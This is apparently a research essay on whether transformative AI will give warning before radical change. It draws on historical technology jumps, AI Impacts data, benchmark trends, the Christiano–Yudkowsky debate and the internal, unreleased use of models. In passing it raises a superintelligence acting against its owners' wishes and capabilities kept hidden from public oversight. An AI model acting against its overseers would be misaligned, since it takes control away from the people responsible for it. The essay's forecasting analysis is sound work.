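People have also extrapolated badly from longer records. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction. He concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, prefers S-shaped curves that level off. He fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now about 92 per cent.

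The political scientists Fisher and Severini object to both methods because each treats very different processes as if they followed the same pattern. Historians have become wary of generalising from Britain in particular. According to Riello and O'Brien, few of them still treat its industrial revolution as a model for how other countries industrialised, and it is a more distant comparison for AI than for another country such as Belgium.

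Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone claim much less than Adams did. They argue only that smaller changes tend to come before larger ones, without extrapolating a curve or predicting a date, and they say only that the two cases appear to fit this pattern.

A harder problem is that we may call steam transformative only in hindsight, because a revolution followed it. Between 1760 and 1800, Britain added 50,000 horsepower of water power and only 30,000 of steam, so an observer in 1800 might well have picked the water wheel as the technology to watch. Cotton machinery would have been another good guess, and inventors originally developed all its major advances for sources of power other than steam.

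If AI radically transforms the world, historians will be able to say that the computer came first, and the pattern will have held a third time. But computers have existed since the 1940s, and a forerunner that early doesn't help anyone judge whether RTAI is two years away or fifty.

Fixing the criteria beforehand would help, and the three levels of transformative AI are partly an attempt to do so. An economist can measure a rise in productivity without knowing what will follow. But measured by productivity, steam's effects were late and modest, as Crafts's table shows.

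### Forerunners that led nowhere

The argument also works backward from the revolutions, so it can show only whether radical changes have forerunners. To find out whether a transformative technology is a good sign that something larger is coming, we have to start from the technologies and see what followed them.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give nuclear weapons as an example of a technology that led to nothing broader. But nuclear weapons were only narrowly transformative, so they don't show that change on the scale of TAI can stop there. Electricity does show this, because it changed most of life but didn't lead to a second industrial revolution as large as the first.

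Following the physicist and economist Robert Ayres, the two authors list five technological transformations since 1770. Ayres identifies the first two, in which coal and steam replaced older sources of power, with the industrial revolution. The other three centred on electricity and the combustion engine, on mass production, and on computers. None of these three has yet led to a change as large as the industrial revolution, although computers might still do so through AI. Anyone who had taken each transformation as a sign of a radical one would so far have been right once and wrong three times.

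Every revolution could have a forerunner even if most possible forerunners are not followed by one. The arrival of TAI would therefore be a reason for policymakers to prepare for RTAI, but weak evidence that RTAI was close.

### Why steam led further than electricity

We could predict radical change better if we knew what distinguishes the few transformative technologies that lead to it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask why steam led to so much more change than electricity did, but leave the question to future research.

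One explanation, which follows from the economists' mistake, is that steam and coal together removed the limit that had ended every earlier period of growth. Electricity made power far more convenient, but only after that limit was gone. Growth accounting would largely miss this difference because it measures how much steam added to growth in a given year, not whether growth could have continued without it.

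Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run but did little for productivity at first. He thinks AI could be the basis of another such revolution if it makes research more productive.

For AI, that limit would be human labour, including the labour of researchers. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that AI is already beginning to look like a general purpose technology, and that it would probably cause change comparable to the two great revolutions if it ultimately replaced people in most kinds of work.

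This supports the third step of the argument better than two old cases can. Suppose every job consists of many small tasks of equal length, and AI does its share of them instantly. When AI can do half the tasks, each worker produces twice as much. At 90 per cent, each produces ten times as much, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. If AI takes over the tasks one after another, output will double, which is a large change, well before it rises a hundredfold. Kishtainy adds a reason to expect that some tasks will take longer to automate. Much of the economy is physical, and AI would have to learn to poach eggs and cut hair before it could take over completely.

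The conclusion depends on AI learning the tasks one at a time. If a single system learned to do nearly all of them within a few weeks, there would be almost no time between the doubling and the hundredfold rise.

A similar condition applies to the objection that a cluster of technologies, not steam alone, produced the industrial revolution. A cluster should give more warning than a single invention if its parts mature at different times, as they did in Britain, where people could have noticed the cotton mills before the railways. AI is also a cluster of technologies, but one general system might supply most of them at once.

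### Crude and expensive beginnings

Another reason to expect forerunners is that new technologies start out bad. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that new general purpose technologies have always begun crude and expensive. At first people use them only where they pay best, and they find more uses as the technology improves. A horsepower of steam, for example, cost about £33 a year in 1760, when the engines worked in mines, and £4 in 1910.

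The same happened with transistors. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of general purpose technologies in military history, notes that hearing aids and computers contained semiconductors within a decade of the transistor's invention. The telecommunications industry took much longer to adopt them, even though the hope of improving telecommunications had largely inspired the research. A large industry needs complementary inventions, new skills and a different way of organising its work before it can use such a technology fully.

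Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a very high bar for AI, requiring it to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They stress how much could happen below that bar. AI might surpass people but be too expensive for most uses, or be cheap but fail at many tasks. Either kind of AI could plausibly change society as much as electricity did, and so give warning of RTAI.

Unlike a mill owner, who had to buy another steam engine for each new mill, a company that has spent billions on training a model can serve more customers without training it again. If the model is cheap to run from the start, expense won't confine it to a few uses. Crudeness would still limit its uses, unless the developer kept the crude versions to itself.

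### Decades then, months now

Even a reliable forerunner might come only shortly before the radical change. Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years. For electricity in the United States, the lag was about 40 years from the first commercial power stations. Two cases are too few to justify halving the lag again and predicting 20 years for AI. Kishtainy says only that AI's effect will probably come faster than those of earlier general purpose technologies, if computers are any guide.

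AI could change much faster than steam power did. The cost of steam power fell about eightfold between 1760 and 1910. The International AI Safety Report estimates that the computing power language models need for a given performance falls threefold each year. At that rate, an eightfold fall takes about two years. If AI went through the whole history of steam a hundred times faster, the 81 years from Watt's patent to 1850 would take just under ten months, the length of the warning period in the example of the rapid shift. The historical argument is therefore compatible with less than a year's notice.

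Society might not be able to change at that speed, because costs were only part of what slowed the adoption of steam. People also had to build factories and move to the towns around them. Unlike a steam engine, AI might help with its own adoption, but Sarma and colleagues also report the opposing view, that regulatory approval, legal liability and the time needed to reorganise firms will cause delays however capable the AI is.

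The evidence so far fits both views. People have taken up AI at unprecedented speed, but Sarma and colleagues find no effect yet on the economy as a whole. That could mean adoption is slow where it matters, or that firms are still paying for changes that will raise productivity later. The figures for steam in 1800 were just as ambiguous. Steam power had grown sevenfold in forty years but raised output per worker by less than half a per cent.

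## How often technology jumps ahead of its trend

Ordinary technologies provide many more cases to count than the two revolutions do. If technologies often jump far ahead of their past trends, a radical shift becomes more plausible. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for such jumps in technologies ranging from pyramids to chess programs.

### Measuring a jump in years

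The researchers started with the best performance to date on some measure, such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing. They estimated how quickly it had been improving, then calculated how many years early each new record came. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development raises it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

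AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

The size of a jump depends heavily on which curve researchers fit to past data. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, and by that standard the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

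### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its trend (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). They are the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

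Twelve of the trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one such jump. The average trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent.

That average gives a short record as much weight as a long one. Pooling the years of all the trends instead gives a rate of about 0.02 per cent a year, or 0.4 per cent over 20 years. The pooled rate is low largely because some records cover thousands of years with hardly any data.

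Nuclear weapons were one of the biggest jumps. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had doubled twice, from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another eleven doublings at once. At the old pace, those doublings would have taken more than 5,000 years. AI Impacts, using the detailed data, estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress.

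The two AI trends in the study are very different from this. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped ahead of its trend by as much as ten years, and Grace found the curve so smooth that a point four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend consisted of just two years of competition results, so it is weak evidence either way.

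### Why 2 per cent could be too high or too low

The rate probably overstates how often technology in general jumps, because the researchers went looking for jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching the internet for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes, then chose the trends that seemed promising and had usable data. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

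Poor early data can also make a jump appear where there was none. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 look more than a thousand years ahead of trend, probably because nobody recorded the machines that came before them. The robustness test removes many such cases, and only 14 of 39 large jumps passed it.

For AI, though, an annual rate of jumps may be too low. A year of AI research brings far more progress than a year of pyramid building did, so AI passes through more levels at which a jump could occur. Grace also reports that, on average, 14 per cent of the progress in a trend came from large, robust jumps. If we think of RTAI as a level that AI will eventually reach, that share is more relevant than the number of jumps per year.

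The choice affects how much effort the radical shift deserves. If its probability were 2 per cent, work on it would have to avert 49 times as much harm per unit as work on the other shifts to be equally worthwhile, but at 14 per cent it would have to avert only about six times as much. Neither figure is the probability of a radical shift, because a jump to RTAI would be radical only if it started below TAI. The choice of trends also inflates the 14 per cent figure.

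A century of progress is also an odd measure for a field that moves this fast. On the accelerated route, a jump all the way from TAI to RTAI would equal only 6.6 years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as even a moderate jump.

### Big ships and syphilis deaths

Most of the 38 trends measure what machines or materials can do, whereas a radical shift is a jump in what happens to people. AI Impacts sorted the trends into technical measures (basic physical quantities), product measures (goods and services people use), industry measures and societal measures. It also separated features, such as a ship's size, from measures of how well something does its job.

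| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of over ten years | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All others, including industry and society | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

These counts include jumps that were not robust. Product features jump most often, perhaps because somebody can push one feature to an extreme without making the product much more useful. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month.

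The last row is the most relevant to a radical shift, and it has the least data. All five of its jumps appear to come from European book production, for which the researchers had a figure only every fifty or hundred years. Their main societal example is syphilis in the United States. Penicillin was a famous breakthrough, but deaths from the disease never fell ten years ahead of trend, partly because an earlier drug had already greatly improved treatment.

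Eight trends are not enough to show that society changes smoothly even when technology jumps, and some important effects don't appear in the obvious statistics. For example, AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power. Anyone tracking only cost would have missed that one aircraft could now destroy a city.

### A count from a list nobody picked for jumps

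To avoid hand-picking trends, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each one and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He decided that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps seemed big to him, which is 24 per cent of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be four technologies, or 8 per cent of the list.

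Sempere also estimated how long the big jumps took to arrive. Excluding printing, the average wait was 88 years, counted from the start of the technology or from 1750, whichever was later. That is roughly a 1 per cent chance each year for a technology that jumps at some point. If about one technology in ten ever jumps, the chance for any given technology is about 0.1 per cent a year.

This matches AI Impacts' rate, but the match depends on a guess that closer study would confirm a third of the big jumps. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because Sempere judged whole fields, some as broad as robotics, while AI Impacts judged specific measures. A broad field contains many measures, so at least one is likely to have jumped.

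For AI, he raised his estimate to a 30 per cent chance of a large, robust jump at some point. He put the chance of it arriving at about 2 per cent a year, assuming it comes at all. Together, these figures give a chance of about 10 per cent over 20 years. He said he based the adjustment on his experience as a forecaster and not on a formal method, so it is better read as one informed person's opinion than as a result of the count.

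### Whether AI is an exception

The general rate of jumps would matter little if AI were especially prone to them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that it is. The group found none convincing but considered the question open. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* credits Ben Garfinkel with distinguishing between a jump to extremely capable AI and an explosion of progress afterwards. Self-improving AI is mostly relevant to the explosion, and raises different issues.

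One argument that AI could jump ahead of its trend is based on human evolution. Humans separated from other apes recently by evolutionary standards, yet they became far more successful. If a small change in brains made so much difference, a small improvement in AI might too. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, such as physics. If it had been, mediocre physicists with smaller brains would probably have come first. Human success may also owe more to language, which lets groups share what they learn, than to individual intelligence.

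The reply seems right. AI developers do aim at useful abilities, and they sell the mediocre versions along the way. The evolutionary argument therefore gives little reason to expect a jump.

Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea, so whoever finds it will go from poor AI to excellent AI in a single step. AI Impacts answers that people have discovered many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. Deep learning may already be the idea, in which case the remaining work is mostly adding computing power. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because a new training method can push AI ahead of its trend. The best recent example is reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, but they moved AI ahead by months rather than decades.

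A third reason AI might seem special is that although training a human-level system is expensive, its developer can then run a great many copies. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers at almost no cost, but it replaces one that was nearly as good. Copying can make a jump larger, but it can't create one unless the developer had kept its earlier systems to itself.

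AI might also start high on some new measure. The first aeroplane couldn't fly far, but it was already 40 feet wide, and nobody had worked up to that width from smaller machines. AI Impacts thinks that such examples tend to be unimportant, because a new trait valuable enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and those jumps are rare. That is plausible, but the investigation covered very few broad measures, so we don't know how rare such jumps are.

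The most persuasive argument is about thresholds, and two of AI Impacts' own cases support it. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could already go about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect Atlantic travel until one could fly far enough to cross. When one did, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Something similar happened with missiles in 1957, because a rocket must be extremely fast to reach another continent.

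Reliability could be a threshold of this kind for AI. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the job correctly in only 37 per cent of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰), so somebody has to check everything it does. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and an employer might let it work alone.

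AI Impacts has two replies. The first is that people work harder to reach a valuable threshold. If guns became a hundred times as useful above a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach it. The first such guns would be so expensive that buyers would gain little. But this argument applies poorly to AI, because a company can spread the cost of training a model over millions of users.

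The better reply is that tasks and the people who perform them differ, so AI passes many small thresholds at different times. Society as a whole would jump only if a large share of those thresholds lay close together.

A weaker form of the threshold argument therefore holds, in which abrupt change is quite likely in particular occupations and possible across the whole economy. People who tracked the right measure could also have some warning of such a jump. Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the 1957 jump. In the reliability example, if the error rate halved every six months, the improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent would take about 20 months.

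### What frontier AI has done since 2024

AI Impacts said it would expect more jumps if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial one on a measure that people had been trying to improve. Researchers now have much better data on the progress that came after chess programs and AlexNet.

AI progress is difficult to track over several years because models soon reach the top score on most tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a single scale, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

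Progress on the index has clearly sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked this by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and testing how well each curve predicted later results.

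On three of the measures, two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three are weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to give better ones, so progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

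We can estimate the size of one step with AI Impacts' method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 136.6 on the index in September 2024, and o1 scored about 142.7 in December. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about a year instead of three months, so the jump was about nine months. The scores are uncertain by a few points, so the true jump could be quite different, but it is nowhere near ten years.

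The faster growth afterwards matters more than the jump. Grace noticed the same combination in older technologies. Of the 15 AI Impacts trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 discovery. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump in AI ability could serve as a warning that faster progress is likely to follow.

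A more recent jump was in hacking. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of cybersecurity skills and found the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The model was much better than its predecessors at exploiting weaknesses in software. It is less clear whether it was much better at finding them, because the organisations using it also began spending far more on the search.

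The same model may not have been a jump in general ability. Todd reports that outside observers thought it was on trend on Epoch's public index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, however, it was 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released days later, was within about a point of the line. An index that averages many skills tends to smooth out a jump in one of them, so the general trend can look steady while a dangerous ability moves ahead.

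A seven-month jump matters more when the warning period is short. In the invented example, it would use up less than a tenth of the accelerated route's warning period but most of the rapid route's ten months.

Some apparent jumps are only one company catching up. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis scores the Google model at 53 on its own index, 23 points above Google's previous model outside the smaller Flash range. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already had the same score, so the best available AI had not improved by that measure. The last model to hold a long lead was GPT-4, which topped Epoch's index for about a year. The Decoder reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times, starting in February 2024, that the typical leader lasted about seven weeks, and that the gains from one leader to the next became smaller.

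A large jump might now be hard to detect. The research organisation METR measures AI by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. The Decoder cites Anthropic's figures showing that this length rose from four minutes for a model released in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and that it now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, because the model was near the limit of what the existing tasks could measure. On those tasks, a model capable of a month's work might score about the same as one capable of two or three days' work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

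Researchers can track progress without devising harder and harder tasks by using pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures after OpenAI had released its own, and loss falls over time at both companies. But pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning among the likely causes of the recent acceleration. Loss could therefore stay on trend while the capabilities of finished models improved faster than their trend.

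Developers have better evidence than the public, but outsiders can rarely check it. When METR studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic in October 2026, most of the staff involved judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. A doubled pace would not be a jump, but it would cut the accelerated route's warning from 6.6 years to 3.3 if AI's impact on society sped up by the same factor.

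## Whether a secret project could leap ahead of everyone else

The general rate of jumps covers every kind of technology, but the radical shift that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone described in 2019 has a specific cause, a stealth research programme with one innovative idea. For such a programme to cause the shift, the idea would have to be powerful enough to take AI all the way to RTAI, everybody else would have to miss it, and the programme would have to hide its work until the end and then release the result all at once.

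### The argument from competition

Paul Christiano gave reasons to doubt that this could happen in 2021, in a long written exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would transform the world. They were not discussing the four shifts, but Christiano's case applies to the stealth programme almost directly:

1. The more valuable an invention would be, the more people try to make it, so many well-funded groups will be searching for very powerful AI.
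2. Valuable technologies usually need a great deal of supporting work, and small ideas rarely have large effects by themselves.
3. Work on that scale takes money, chips and electricity in amounts that outsiders can see.
4. Any project that reached very powerful AI would therefore have rivals close behind it, and people would already be using weaker versions.

The Wright brothers, two bicycle makers, beat everyone else to powered flight, which seems to show that a small project can leap ahead. Christiano answered that their aeroplane was nearly useless. Many people could see that something like it was possible, but few tried to build one because there was so little money in it. Aeroplanes became important only after years of improvement, and by then a whole industry was making them.

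He explained AlphaGo in a similar way. Individual programmers had set the earlier records in computer Go, so a large laboratory could get a few years ahead by taking the problem seriously. He thought nobody could do the same once companies had invested trillions of dollars in AI, and he expected progress to become steadier as the field grew.

Weaker versions of a powerful AI should come first because they are profitable. In his 2018 essay on takeoff, Christiano imagined somebody raising enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argued that six months earlier, somebody else could probably have raised half as much to train an AI that would only transform the world, and made enormous profits. If this argument is right, a radical shift is unlikely. The shift could still be just as rapid, though, because six months is a short time.

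### Ideas that everyone missed

Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but he didn't think the work required a large industry or useful predecessors. He thought 20 or 200 people were sometimes enough. His example was AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Other researchers already knew about many of its ingredients, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them, and the result shocked specialists whom the first AlphaFold had already surprised. Christiano was less impressed because he guessed that the program's economic value was fairly small. He would be surprised by an invention worth far more than the research behind it cost.

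A predecessor can also be almost as good as its successor and still achieve nothing. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, the number of neutrons shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times the size, the number grows by about the same factor. Yudkowsky pointed out that the nearly working predecessor of the first reactor was the same pile of uranium an hour earlier. He expected AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold.

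His other objection was that useful predecessors might not change society much. Designing a coronavirus vaccine took about a day, and most of the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it. A company might likewise have AI that could drive a car perfectly, and still be waiting for approval when it built something far more powerful. This is a serious problem for using the competition argument to predict warning, because weaker versions serve as a warning only if they change society, and regulation could prevent that even in a field full of competitors.

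Holden Karnofsky, who also took part, worried that Yudkowsky's reasoning would apply to too many other cases. If some undiscovered fact could give one group a decisive lead, he found it hard to see why he shouldn't give a 5 per cent chance of success to every start-up with a plausible plan to revolutionise its industry. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought AI was a special case because general intelligence had already allowed one species to take over the world.

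Christiano's argument has its own problem, because it is unclear which field has to be crowded. In 1903 few people were working on aeroplanes, but many more were working on flight, including balloons and airships. If a small team reached RTAI by an unusual method, a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that AI was crowded but work on that method wasn't. A fair test has to name the field in advance. For the radical shift, the field should be the search for more capable general AI, because a stealth programme would have to beat everyone else at that.

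### How far apart the developers are

Another participant, the researcher Carl Shulman, expected the leaders in a new technology to be months to a few years ahead of their followers. The gap in AI is now near the bottom of that range.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each open model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

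These figures may understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not.

The leading companies are also close together. In October, models from four developers scored within five points of one another on Artificial Analysis's index. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

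A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Suppose the invented index measures what each developer's best system could do. A developer would need a lead as long as the whole warning period to reach RTAI at 100 before any rival reached TAI at 10. That period is 6.6 years on the accelerated route and ten months on the rapid one. With a three-month lead, the developer would be at about 11 on the accelerated route when its nearest rival reached 10. On the rapid route it would be at 20, a much bigger advantage but still far short of 100.

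New ideas haven't stayed exclusive for long either. Reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, were the best recent example of a new method pushing AI ahead of its trend. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 caught up with the first of them when it came out in January 2025, 130 days behind by Raschka's count.

But DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's release that such a model was possible. Followers can also train their own systems on a released model's answers, a method called distillation. A secret project would give its rivals neither advantage, so it might keep its lead longer than these gaps suggest. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader had held its model back for six months, Kimi would have been about nine months behind, nearly the lead that the rapid route requires.

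### The same discoveries in two companies

Two events in late 2026 give a rare view of what competitors were doing with unreleased models. On 26 October, OpenAI released an algorithm that its AI had found for 3-SAT, a logic problem that would always take exponential time according to a standard hypothesis. Anthropic posted its own algorithm and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of it without human help on 16 October. OpenAI's release came ten days later, so it can't have prompted the discovery.

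Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models.

These cases support part of what each side said in 2021. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Cryptographers look for such weaknesses for a living, and theorists had studied 3-SAT for decades. So large communities of experts did overlook important ideas, as Yudkowsky said they could. But two competitors then found them at roughly the same time, as Christiano would expect. Both companies had probably just built models that were good enough. If so, such discoveries depend more on general capability, in which no developer has a long lead, than on one person's brilliant idea.

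The evidence is limited, though. The two companies didn't say they had found the same weaknesses. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, so one may have been months ahead of the other. We are also more likely to hear about a discovery if two companies have made it. If one of them had found a much better way to train AI and kept it secret, outsiders wouldn't know to count it.

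### Gradual inside, sudden outside

Both companies knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did, whichever company was first. A secret leap, in which one project gets far ahead of all its competitors, is different from secret use, in which a leading developer keeps its best system for itself. Competition is a good argument against a secret leap but a weaker one against secret use, which requires no brilliant idea and no break in the trend.

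Suppose a company's public system is at 9 on the index, just below TAI, and its internal systems double in potential every three months. If the company releases nothing for a year, its next release will be at 144, well beyond RTAI. Outsiders will see a sudden jump, although its engineers will have seen four ordinary doublings. If potential doubled only every two years, the same delay would take the system from 9 to about 13, and hardly anyone would notice the change.

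The example also assumes that no rival releases anything better during that year. One competitor that had a system at 20 and needed customers would be enough to alert the public. Secret use on this scale therefore requires either a long lead or rivals that also prefer to keep their best systems to themselves.

Many AI researchers expect something like the latter. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. They were more divided on whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected these models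 to stay internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or other circumstances.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling a tool for building better AI would help a company's competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned limited computing power, since chips that serve customers can't also run experiments. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Six thought companies would worry about others copying or misusing the model.

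However, ten interviewees cited the need for money as an obstacle to secrecy. A start-up founder said that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see growing revenue. Seven interviewees expected governments to intervene. Employees might also leak the news, or companies might not be able to resist boasting.

A company can satisfy investors and keep its advantage by selling a weaker version of its best model. One interviewee expected developers to train a large model, keep it private, and distil it into cheaper ones for customers. The public would then see AI improve and might see it change society, so the shift wouldn't have to be radical. But people would underestimate how far the best systems had come.

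These are the opinions of 25 people. The researchers invited 182, and ten of those who took part came through professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. The participants' reasons are more useful than the exact number who held each view, because they show what would have to change for companies to choose differently. For example, cheaper chips would weaken one reason for secrecy, and profits from internal research would weaken the main reason for release.

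### The silent intelligence explosion

In Forethought's silent intelligence explosion, unlike its turbocharged economy, AI has only modest effects before a sudden breakthrough. This path is usually a radical shift, but not by definition, partly because it depends on how modest those earlier effects are. If AI had transformed only programming, the shift could still be radical, but if it had changed most of working life, TAI would already have arrived. Forethought sets no threshold between these cases.

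Even after an intelligence explosion, smaller changes could still come before radical ones if the system's owners released it slowly. A superintelligence that acted against its owners' wishes would be unlikely to allow such a gradual transition.

Forethought thinks the case for concentrating on the silent path is weak. Today's AI seems close to what several large transformations would require, technology rarely makes large jumps, and people can adopt a new tool quickly once it is good enough. Forethought also suspects that this path gets too much attention because it is easy to picture. AGI would arrive in a world much like the present one, whereas the other paths require us to imagine governments, companies and public opinion that AI has already changed.

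Those reasons count against the breakthrough more than against secrecy. A company could have AI capable of transforming many industries, face no technical obstacle to selling it, and still decide that research was a better use of its chips. The world would then look much as it does on the silent path, even if no single idea had been decisive.

Forethought also suggests that people could influence which transformation comes first by speeding up AI that helps people understand events, coordinate or make other AI safe, so that society has these tools before it faces superintelligence. Bringing these smaller transformations forward would make a radical shift less likely. However, profits from the new uses might pay for faster research into more dangerous ones.

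### How long companies wait and what they must disclose

OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on GPT-4 before releasing it, as Field and colleagues note. This is the clearest figure for such a delay, and it dates from early 2023. Waiting is often sensible because it gives a company time to test its models. But more progress goes unseen during a six-month delay when AI improves faster. Six months covers two doublings if potential doubles every three months, but only a quarter of one if it doubles every two years.

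Disclosure rules mostly require developers to inform the government rather than the public. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The five dated commitments under the White House Accord provide for outside auditors, who might see unreleased models, but don't require companies to announce that those models exist.

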